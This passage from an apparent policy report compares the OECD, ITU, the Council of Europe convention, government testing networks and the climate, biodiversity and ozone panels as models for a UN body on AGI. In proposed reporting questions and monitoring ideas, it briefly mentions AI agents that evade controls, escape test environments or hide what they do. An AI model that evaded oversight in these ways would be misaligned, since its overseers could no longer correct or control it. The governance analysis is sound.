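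In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that filling in the form helped companies clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their own procedures, but the reports were less useful to outsiders. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. They were difficult to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most reports did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave results.

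The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, with tick-box answers alongside the written ones and new questions on AI agents. More than 50 organisations had promised to use it, according to OECD (2026). By 19 November, the OECD had listed 35 reports in the new format, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had pledged in May but was not on the list.

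No Chinese company was on it either. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that has formally adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China, the second-largest AI power, meets none of these conditions. The OECD also publishes reports without checking them and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential, which is the information an early-warning body would most want.

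A UN body would be foolish to design a rival to the OECD's reporting form. It could ask the OECD to add a few questions to the next version: whether a company uses unreleased models for its own AI research, how quickly it can shut down every running copy, and how often its agents evaded controls in the past year. The answers would be public and unverified, but companies take some legal risk when they lie in public. The UN could then offer the same form to Chinese developers, who would send their answers to UN offices in Geneva or New York. The OECD will analyse reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so the next revision is probably far enough away for the UN to propose these questions.

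### Who is missing from the OECD's work

The OECD has permanent analysts, regular dues from its members and a network of more than 500 outside experts. The UN Scientific Panel has 40 members, who all have other jobs, and a borrowed secretariat. On resources alone, the OECD is better equipped for almost any continuous monitoring.

The weakness of building on existing bodies is their limited membership. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven initiatives and found that 118 UN members were absent from all of them. These were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the Western group.

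GPAI has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, with Malta and Saudi Arabia joining in February 2026. Neither was among the 118, since Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20 and Malta to the Western group. Senegal is still GPAI's only African member. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, applicants must adhere to the OECD's recommendation, show that they promote AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. They also need the consent of every existing member.

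Brookings argues that a body can start small and become inclusive over time, noting that GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years. But at that rate, GPAI would need another 42 years to add the 147 UN members still outside it.

These absences matter less for collecting data than for setting rules about acceptable risk. Chad's lack of a vote at the OECD does not make a count of incidents wrong, though the count may miss incidents in Chad.

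For AGI, the most damaging absence is that of China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. It is not among the 118 because it endorsed the G20 principles and signed the Bletchley Declaration. An AGI observatory that relied on the OECD for its information would therefore have far more information about American developers than about Chinese ones, and China would have good reason to distrust its warnings.

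The OECD works by consensus, so the United States could block a formal agreement to share staff or unpublished data with a UN body on AGI. It would have less reason to object if the UN used only the OECD's published data, and it could not prevent this.

International tax shows how badly relations between the UN and the OECD can go. OECD members had led negotiations on global tax rules for years. In November 2023, 125 states voted in a General Assembly committee to begin work on a UN tax convention. Forty-eight voted against, including most OECD members, and the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Camelli and de Mooij cite the tension between the two processes as an example of what AI governance should avoid. Developing countries had a real grievance about representation, as they do with AI. A UN body on AGI is less likely to cause a similar conflict if it uses the OECD's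 data and does not claim to replace the organization.

### UNESCO and the ITU

Within the UN, the Advisory Body assigned ethics and governance capacity to UNESCO, technical standards to the ITU, and military AI to the disarmament office. It listed other agencies for areas such as health, labour and food. None of these bodies had control of frontier models as a main focus.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has nearly universal support but is not binding. Besides the questionnaire on national readiness that the AGI expert panel wanted to use, UNESCO offers an ethical impact assessment for particular projects. An AGI body could leave this work entirely to UNESCO and use its country studies to find out which governments need help to act on a warning. UNESCO has much less to contribute on the models themselves. It is also about to lose an important member, the United States, which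 announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw at the end of December 2026.

The ITU is more useful for testing. Its members, including governments and companies, write voluntary technical standards, and one of its study groups works on benchmarks for AI. At its July 2026 summit in Geneva, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods. If governments want Chinese and American laboratories to report test results in one format, the ITU is an obvious place to agree on it. A UN certifier that wrote its own formats would duplicate this work.

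Giving the ITU responsibility for the whole AGI problem would be a mistake. Its new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include technology chief executives and heads of state, has made connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That is a worthy cause, but the ITU needs the goodwill of chief executives to pursue it, so it is badly placed to accuse their companies of losing control of a model.

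### The Council of Europe convention

Supporters of a framework convention on AGI could build on an existing one on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed immediately, under President Biden. The parties must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, and report to each other on what they have done.

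The treaty's exclusions would be serious for AGI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. A government could therefore argue that the treaty did not cover the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in until something went wrong.

A UN convention could include the same reporting duties and regular conference of parties. It would need to drop the research exclusion, because a self-improving system would be most dangerous during research. Governments exempted research to protect innovation, and many would resist this change.

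### The network of government testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the only existing group whose members routinely test unreleased models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it in December 2025, dropping the word "safety". They run joint tests to check whether their methods give the same results.

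The American member has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A UN body could not match this access for years, if ever. It would do best to recognise the network's results, much as medical device regulators accept one another's audits.

A UN body would have difficulty getting test results. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, with a classified process for deciding which models are covered. Officials working in that setting may tell a UN body that a model passed, but they are unlikely to show it the tests. Other governments would then have to trust the US government's assessment of American companies.

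China is not in the network, but Chinese researchers do similar work. Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, works at an AI safety institute in Beijing. The UN could ask the network and its Chinese counterparts to run the same tests on an openly available model and compare the answers. This would expose no company secrets and would be a more original contribution than another set of tests.

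### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. In Tanner and colleagues' summary of a policy meeting, unnamed participants noted that no Western and few African countries had taken part. They described the event as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments.

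Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. They rated how strongly the founding text of each emphasises several values, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined the ratings in an index:

*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (human rights + safety)*

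The Chinese organisation scored +2, the UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue 0, GPAI −1 and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. The authors, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conclude that no established body combines membership open to any state, without a test of values, with an agenda that puts development first. They also gave the new organisation one point out of five for having the means to act, such as a budget and voting rules. The scores depend on their reading of short texts, and a founding declaration is weak evidence of what an organisation will do.

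None of the 15 cases in their comparison is both open to every state and weighted towards rights and safety, a second gap that they do not discuss. A UN body on AGI would fill it. The gap could mean that the need has been neglected, or that governments do not want such a body. Consultations before the first Global Dialogue point to the second explanation. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, whereas most of the others put safety first. An AGI body that offered poorer countries only warnings would struggle to win their votes, and they could turn to Shanghai for computing power and training.

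### Gaps and duplication

| Body | Assess research | Monitor | Certify | Make rules | Enforce | Where a UN AGI body would duplicate work or fill a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and GPAI | Yes | Yes, from public information | No | Non-binding | No | Duplicate public incident data; fill the gap on China and private incidents |
| UNESCO | Some | Countries, not models | No | Non-binding | No | Duplicate country assessments; fill the gap on frontier models |
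| ITU | Little | Little | No | Voluntary standards | No | Duplicate test formats; fill the gap on loss of control |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Through parties' reports | No | Binding on parties | Mainly through national law | Duplicate general duties; fill the gap on research |
| Network of government testers | Mainly testing methods | Through members' tests | No | Shared methods | No | Duplicate tests; fill the gap between Chinese and other testers |
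| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of it | Unclear | No sign of it | Duplicate training and aid if it offered them |

The certification column has the fewest entries, but this does not prove that the UN should take on certification, because nobody yet knows how to certify that an AGI is safe. Monitoring is the better opportunity if the UN body covers private incidents and China and leaves the rest to the OECD.

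### Whether overlap is a problem

Scholars use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no single head. Brookings thinks this arrangement is stronger and quicker than one central organisation, and harder for any one interest to capture. Small groups can agree on something that larger ones later adopt. For example, G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD principles, which the G20 took up in 2019. The principles might still not exist if the G7 had waited for all 193 UN members to agree.

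The Carnegie Endowment (2024) made a related case for dividing scientific work between a UN process and a separate body. Governments would take a large part in the UN process, which would cover many subjects over several years, while the separate body would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie was concerned that a purely scientific UN process might water down the discussion of risks and still lack the political legitimacy that government involvement brings. On this view, some overlap is acceptable because it allows one body to work quickly and the other to be accepted by everybody.

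The usual reply is that states will choose whichever forum suits them, and there is plenty of evidence for this. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Three weeks later China gathered the 29 signatories to its new organisation in Shanghai. A government that dislikes what the UN Scientific Panel writes about loss of control can find a meeting where nobody raises the subject. Guey and colleagues describe the Chinese organisation as an attempt to contest existing rules by building a new institution, a strategy that the political scientists Morse and Keohane identified in 2014.

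Both arguments are right, but about different functions. Having several assessments of the same evidence does little harm, and readers can learn from where they disagree. Running two incident monitors wastes money, but each may catch incidents the other misses. Duplication does much more harm when it involves certificates and binding rules. If three bodies could certify an AGI, developers would apply to the most lenient one, and governments that wanted the developers' business would defend that body's standards.

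Camelli and de Mooij propose a UN mechanism to limit this. It would set a minimum for what developers must document and disclose, compare national rules, and provide templates for countries that want to recognise each other's rules. The ITU and other standards bodies would continue their work. The Secretary-General would also map existing institutions and offer governments a choice of a council, a committee of UN agencies or an observatory to coordinate them.

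The mechanism would do little about AGI unless the minimum included a demanding requirement, such as reporting when a model escapes its test environment. Countries with weak rules would want a minimum they already meet. A UN body could at least publish its comparison of national rules, so that the public could see when a company chose the most lenient regulator.

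## What the climate and biodiversity panels show

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for an international panel on AI. Canada and France had it in mind when they proposed what became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. Like the UN Scientific Panel, it reviews existing research and does none of its own.

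### How the IPCC makes a report

A full assessment has three main reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it, followed by a synthesis report that combines them. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the steps for each main report:

1. Experts draft an outline. Governments amend it and agree on a schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
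3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a first version of the summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Governments approve the summary line by line at a meeting with the authors, then accept the full report.

According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), "approval" means that governments have discussed and agreed on every line, while "acceptance" means only that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. Authors can still correct the chapters after acceptance to make them consistent with the summary, but they must list those changes in writing.

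The IPCC's sixth assessment, the latest it has completed, had 721 volunteer authors from more than 90 countries (IPCC, 2025). Reviewers sent 206,478 comments, about 286 per author, and more than a third concerned the physical-science report. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and at least two review editors per chapter check that they do. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the final report (IPCC, 2024), so readers can check how the authors responded to an objection.

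All this takes a long time. The dates below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, an explainer by a British climate news site.

| Assessment | Start of cycle | Synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
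| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |

Each of the climate panel's assessment cycles has been longer than the one before. The Covid-19 pandemic and an unusually large number of reports delayed the sixth, but the trend began long before then. The first assessment took only 21 months, so an intergovernmental panel does not have to be slow. The climate panel probably slowed down because there was more research to read, more people wanted to comment, and governments had more at stake in the wording. An AI panel that starts quickly is likely to face the same pressures.

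### How the biodiversity panel differs

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 and copied much of the IPCC's procedure. They approve its summaries line by line and accept the chapters. Governments can send written comments between eight and two weeks before the approval meeting, according to IPBES's guide for authors. The comments help the authors prepare but do not lead to a new draft.

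The IPCC and IPBES differ most in what their reports cover. The IPCC covers all of climate science in each cycle, while IPBES usually takes on one topic at a time, such as pollinators, land degradation or invasive species. An IPBES assessment takes about three years. A group of 25 experts, five from each UN region, oversees the science and selects the authors. IPBES authors also use the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, much of which has never appeared in a journal.

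The best-known IPBES report is the 2019 global assessment, in which 145 authors estimated that around a million species face extinction. Governments cited it three years later in the Kunming-Montreal framework, which aims to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. They might have agreed on that target without the assessment.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Scholars usually judge such bodies by three qualities, which David Cash, William Clark and colleagues set out in the early 2000s. A body is credible if experts have good reason to believe its findings. It is relevant if its findings answer questions that decision-makers face and arrive in time to be used. It is legitimate if the people affected think it followed a fair process and took their views seriously.

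Strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another. Suppose a panel wants to report on whether developers can shut down AI agents that have escaped their controls. Letting 193 governments comment on the draft would make the report more legitimate but delay it by months, and by then the agents might be out of use. A government might also press the panel to soften a sentence about a company based in its country, which would make the report less credible. Leaving out company scientists would make the panel look fairer but reduce its expertise.

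Oweke describes the balance mainly as one between science and politics. Too much government involvement damages credibility, and too little leaves scientists writing reports that governments have no use for. But the qualities do not always conflict. The IPCC gains both credibility and legitimacy by publishing its reviewers' comments, and the only drawback is the time this takes.

### What approval achieves

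According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, government approval is one of the main reasons policymakers trust the IPCC. Her account draws partly on her observation of the panel's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022. Once governments have approved a summary, diplomats generally expect none of them to dispute it in the climate negotiations. De Pryck also found that most of the governments' comments make the text clearer, and sometimes make abstract statements more concrete.

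There is decent evidence that the findings matter. Observers credit the fifth assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments review their collective progress under the agreement every five years in a "global stocktake". Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in the first stocktake's workshops and pushed back on countries' arguments. Campaigners have also used the approved summaries as evidence in court.

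It is harder to show that the reports owe this influence to line-by-line approval and not simply to good science. Governments also submitted the UN Environment Programme's yearly emissions reports, which nobody approves line by line, to the first stocktake. Approval also commits a government to little. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

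### What governments take out

Governments can influence a report long before they see a draft. Oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines, for example. But most of the bargaining happens at the approval meeting, which usually lasts a week.

De Pryck describes how governments negotiate the text. The chair puts a sentence on the screen. If a few delegations object, they gather with the authors at the back of the hall for an informal "huddle". If many object, they move to a separate room, where a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country chair the talks, sometimes for days. If that fails, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence. In practice they cannot rewrite a sentence without the authors' consent, but authors are under heavy pressure to compromise.

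In 2014 several governments objected to a graph that showed emissions by countries' income level, and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both were awkward for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. The graph was left out of the Summary for Policymakers, and some of the authors complained that they had produced a summary *by* policymakers. The philosopher John Broome, another author in that cycle, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The governments became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

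Most of this damage is limited to the summary. The chapters keep more of the original language, so some researchers want to give them more attention. In late 2025, governments could not agree on a summary for the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook*, and the agency published the full report without one.

A report on AGI would face a similar problem. The equivalent of the income graph might be a chart of computing power by country, or of serious incidents by the developer's home country. Approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could hold up any sentence about its own companies.

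Line-by-line approval would also bring less benefit for AGI than for climate. The IPCC's approved findings carry weight partly because a climate treaty exists and its members regularly have to consider the science. No AGI treaty exists, so states would have no comparable obligation to consider an approved summary. A UN body on AGI should therefore start without line-by-line approval, as the UN Scientific Panel did. If states adopt a convention, they could ask to approve a short list of findings on which its obligations depend, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and leave the rest to the scientists.

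### The dispute over the next reports

Governments can also weaken an assessment without changing its text, by failing to agree on when it should appear. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and more than three years later its members still have not agreed on a timetable for the three main reports. In earlier cycles, this took them between seven months and just under two years. A timetable is normally a procedural matter and "not negotiated by governments", according to Antigua and Barbuda's delegation, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

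Countries disagree about whether the IPCC should finish all three reports before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want it to, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026).

There are serious arguments for a slower pace, though a country that makes them may also be obstructing the process. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, which leaves them less than three years. Kenya's representative to the IPCC, Patricia Nying'uro, argues that researchers in developing countries need more time to do and publish studies before the cut-off date. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that it is no more rushed than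 the fifth assessment was. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

In October 2026 the members met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session quotes the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, calling it a "profound disappointment". The members did narrow the choice to four schedules. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them. Two would deliver all three reports by September or October 2028, and the other two would delay the last report until February or July 2029.

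The members had not agreed on a budget either, and scientists working on the reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). On 4 December they agreed on money for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). Skea had said earlier in the year that they needed to settle the timetable by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready for the stocktake. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, said that work can continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

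The UN Scientific Panel has some protection against this because the resolution that created it requires a report every year. Governments would have to change the rules to delay one, but they could still underfund the panel or let its mandate lapse.

### The three panels compared

| | IPCC | IPBES | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Agree on outline, schedule and budget; approve the summary line by line | Choose the topics; approve the summary line by line | Appoint the members; hear updates; approve nothing in the report |
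| Speed | Five to seven years or more | About three years for an assessment | One year, with briefs in between |
| Size | 721 authors in the sixth assessment, 664 experts chosen for the seventh | 145 authors for the 2019 global assessment | 40 members |
| Review | Two rounds with outside experts, one of them also with governments; published comments and answers | Outside experts and governments | Members read each other's drafts; no published rules for outside review |
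| Funding | Mainly voluntary contributions from governments | Mainly voluntary contributions from governments | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

All three panels depend on voluntary contributions, which makes them vulnerable to a change of government in a donor country. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, long a major donor to the IPCC, to leave both older panels.

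The lack of outside review is a bigger weakness of the UN Scientific Panel than its freedom from government approval, which gets most of the attention. The panel's forty members have other jobs and could not answer 200,000 comments, but they could probably answer a few thousand if they opened each draft to outside experts for three weeks and published the comments with their replies.

The IPCC's confidence scale would be even easier to copy. The IPCC gives ordinary words fixed meanings: "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. It also rates the amount of evidence and its consistency. To choose between "likely" and "very likely", an author must decide what the evidence supports, and readers can later check how that judgment held up. The UN Scientific Panel uses "may" and "could", which don't require that decision or give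 readers a judgment to check.

### How much AI changes in one cycle

Suppose the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the pace that the UN Scientific Panel cited. The growth over any period is then:

*growth = 2<sup>months ÷ doubling time</sup>*

Over one year, with a doubling time of four months, that is 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight times.

| Period | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
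|---|---|---|---|
| One year, as for the UN Scientific Panel | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| One IPBES assessment | 36 | 35 times | 512 times |
| The IPCC's sixth assessment | 89 | About 6,700 times | About 5 million times |

A system that can do one-hour tasks at the start could do tasks of roughly three to eight hours after a year. After three years, the range would be from about a working week to about three months of full-time work. After a full IPCC cycle, it would be from a little over three working years to about 2,500 working years, though numbers that far out mean very little. These figures are not a forecast. Task length also measures only one kind of ability, and danger does not rise in proportion to it.

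An AI assessment on the same schedule as the sixth climate assessment would have been outlined before large language models were important. The climate assessment began in October 2015, when no computer had beaten a top professional at the board game Go. Governments agreed on its timetable in September 2017, nine months before OpenAI released its first GPT model. The synthesis report came out on 20 March 2023, six days after GPT-4. The AI assessment's writers would have spent years fitting the main subject into chapters meant for something else.

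The comparison is a little unfair to the IPCC, which keeps adding new research to a report until one to three months before it finishes the final draft. The evidence in a new report is therefore much more recent than the length of the cycle suggests, but governments then have to rely on that report for years.

Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. When the UN Scientific Panel's first full report appears in May 2027, the figures in its July 2026 report will be a year old and, if progress continues at the same pace, AI systems will be completing tasks three to eight times as long. Yearly reports can still give a general picture of the field, but they are too infrequent to serve as warnings.

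### Public data and company data

Climate scientists had decades of public measurements before the IPCC existed. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and weather services have kept temperature records since the nineteenth century. A sceptic in any country could get the data and redo the calculations.

Companies hold much of the most important evidence about frontier AI, and even basic facts are missing. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that there is very little evidence on how much people use the main AI models for different purposes. Researchers are publishing a great deal, and NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions that year, but their work is often not about what a government would need to know.

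The older panels offer some help with this problem. IPCC authors may use company and government reports that have not been peer reviewed, as long as they check the quality of what they cite. IPBES has experience with unpublished knowledge. But an author can check a company's claim only if the company shares enough of the evidence behind it.

Another IPCC arrangement fits AI better. Countries report their own greenhouse gas emissions and have reasons to make the numbers look good. An IPCC task force writes the methods they use to calculate those numbers, so methane from one country's cattle is counted in much the same way as methane from another's. A UN body could write similar methods for AI companies to measure, for instance, the share of their AI research that AI systems do, or the number of times agents got around their controls. Companies could still lie, and satellites couldn't detect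 it as they sometimes detect methane leaks, but the companies' numbers would at least be comparable.

### What there is to measure

Climate scientists also agree on how to define what they measure, such as the world's average surface temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. AGI has no agreed measure of this kind.

The lack of a single measure for AGI is a weaker objection to an AI panel than it looks, because biodiversity has no single measure either. IPBES reports on several things, such as how many species are at risk and how much forest is left, and governments have set targets on that basis. An AI panel could likewise report separately on whether systems can improve their successors, break into networks or hide what they are doing, without having to decide whether the result is AGI. In this respect, the biodiversity panel is a better model than the climate panel.

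Estimating the danger is harder. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best methods. Nuclear engineers can break an accident into steps. If a pump fails once in 100 emergencies and its backup, independently, also fails once in 100, both fail about once in 10,000. This works only if engineers can list in advance most of the ways the plant might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended surroundings, so most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without giving them probabilities.

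A panel that only reviews existing research cannot fill that gap, because there is little to review. Climate scientists can test their models against the past century's climate, but there has been no severe loss of control over AI to test a model against.

### The case for keeping the model

Bommasani thinks the IPCC's way of building consensus would suit AI, and he denies that researchers disagree too much for it to work. IPCC authors reach agreement through debate instead of voting. When they can't agree, they can report the disagreement in the assessment by describing the competing interpretations and how uncertain each one is.

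He also distinguishes summarising evidence from forming a consensus, which people often confuse. Summarising evidence means collecting what studies have found, which he thought the International AI Safety Report already did well. Forming a consensus means getting a scientific community to work out what it jointly believes. When he wrote, before the UN Scientific Panel existed, he found no established process for this in AI policy. He would give the task to NeurIPS, whose 2024 meeting drew more than 16,000 people. The conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, but he thinks its existing rules on conflicts of interest show how to manage this.

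His answer on disagreement is convincing, because experts who give very different odds of a loss of control can still agree on which experiments would change their minds, and governments would find that useful. He is less convincing on missing evidence, since thousands of researchers who have not seen a company's internal results can agree and still be wrong. NeurIPS would also have little legitimacy with governments, which have no part in running it.

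Jackson and colleagues deal more directly with the evidence problem. They want independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which would let vetted experts see details too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. They also want institutions that keep models of risk up to date. That requires continuous work, like a weather service's, rather than a report every few years. A standing panel could do it if it had permanent staff.

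The long cycle does have the advantage, as Oweke notes, of leaving time for an extensive review of the drafts. Some findings about AI, such as whether a licensing law reduced accidents or why a training method produces deceptive behaviour, could wait for that review because they should still hold two years later. Figures for the length of task an agent can complete will be out of date by then. A UN body could give its more durable findings a full outside review and publish capability figures in short briefs.

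## Faster and smaller scientific assessments

Four other scientific bodies are better models for an AGI panel than the climate and biodiversity panels. Engineers advise the parties to the ozone treaty, a UN committee assesses the effects of radiation, 21 experts are studying nuclear war for the General Assembly, and a group led by Yoshua Bengio has reported on AI safety since 2024.

### Engineers who advise the ozone treaty

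The Montreal Protocol has three assessment panels. One covers the science of the ozone layer and another the harm ozone loss does to people and nature. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes for the damaging chemicals. It is the most useful model for AGI because much of its expertise comes from companies.

This technology panel has about 20 members. Five committees of about 20 people each do the detailed work on subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, governments that belong to the treaty nominate the panel's members and appoint them for up to four years. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or employers.

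Some committee members work for companies with a direct stake in the subject. Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese maker of HFCs and other fluorinated gases. He discloses this in his public declaration of interests in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*.

The rules assume that experts have interests and try to limit the damage:

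- Members declare jobs, shares, patents and research grants every year, and report any material change within 30 days.
- A member who cannot reveal an interest, perhaps because it is a trade secret, must say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
- Three-quarters of the panel can bar a colleague from an area of work if talks fail to resolve a conflict.
- A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest.
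- Reports must reflect minority views.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI, which keeps its members' declarations private, could adopt most of this immediately. The trade-secret rule would be harder to apply, because a scientist who works on unreleased models would have to leave almost every discussion of what frontier AI can do.

### From a government's request to a decision

Parties to the ozone treaty must reassess its limits at least every four years. They also put specific questions to the panels at their annual meetings, and the technology panel usually replies in time for the following year's meetings. Its most demanding regular task is to review requests for exemptions. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes how this works for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer:

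1. A government that wants farmers to keep using it applies by 24 January. It must have determined that the farmers have no workable alternative and that losing the pesticide would seriously disrupt the market.
2. A committee of the technology panel reviews the request and normally publishes initial recommendations in May.
3. Governments discuss them in June or July, and the applicant can send more information.
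4. The committee makes final recommendations, and the parties decide at the end of the year.

The process worked even with a powerful country that had asked for large amounts. The amount the parties approved for the United States fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016, as growers switched to alternatives.

An AGI convention could handle dangerous training runs in a similar way. A developer would apply through its government, engineers would judge whether a safer method could achieve the same purpose, and the parties would decide whether to allow the run. But eleven months is far too long for an AI company to wait, so the parties would probably have to let a small committee decide under rules they had agreed beforehand.

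### Why the limits became tighter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

Carvalho (1998) explains in *Technology Assessment for the Montreal Protocol* that the negotiators built continual assessment into the treaty because later science might call for stricter controls. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, organised the panels in 1988 to guide how quickly the parties tightened the limits. Tolba wanted industry to take part, but accepted only qualified experts and let them publish without political censorship.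 Andersen and Carvalho both co-chaired the technology panel, which gives them a reason to judge it favourably.

Engineers were valuable because the debate had shifted from whether CFCs did harm to whether anyone could manage without them. Until 1988, refrigeration and air-conditioning companies claimed that the alternatives were unsafe or unavailable. But in 1987 experts from five countries had estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A household refrigerator contained roughly a kilogram of CFCs, mostly in its insulating foam, so substitutes would add about $3 to $7 to its cost. A government that knew this had much less reason to believe that a ban would ruin the industry.

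Companies also disagreed with each other. In the 1970s the American firm SC Johnson broke with other makers of spray cans by selling products without CFCs and advertising against its competitors.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives large producers more of the credit. Companies such as DuPont and ICI first opposed a binding treaty, later supported one, and influenced what governments asked for. If he is right, good technical advice was necessary but could not have overcome united opposition from the producers.

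The closest AGI equivalent of a substitute chemical is a safeguard that lets a developer keep working. If engineers showed that isolating AI agents from the internet during training added 3% to the cost, companies could still object to a rule requiring it, but they could no longer argue that it was impossible to follow.

### How UNSCEAR worked around military secrets

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955, when American, Soviet and British nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout. The year before, fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them had died. The Assembly chose fifteen countries for the committee, including the three that were testing weapons, and each sent scientists.

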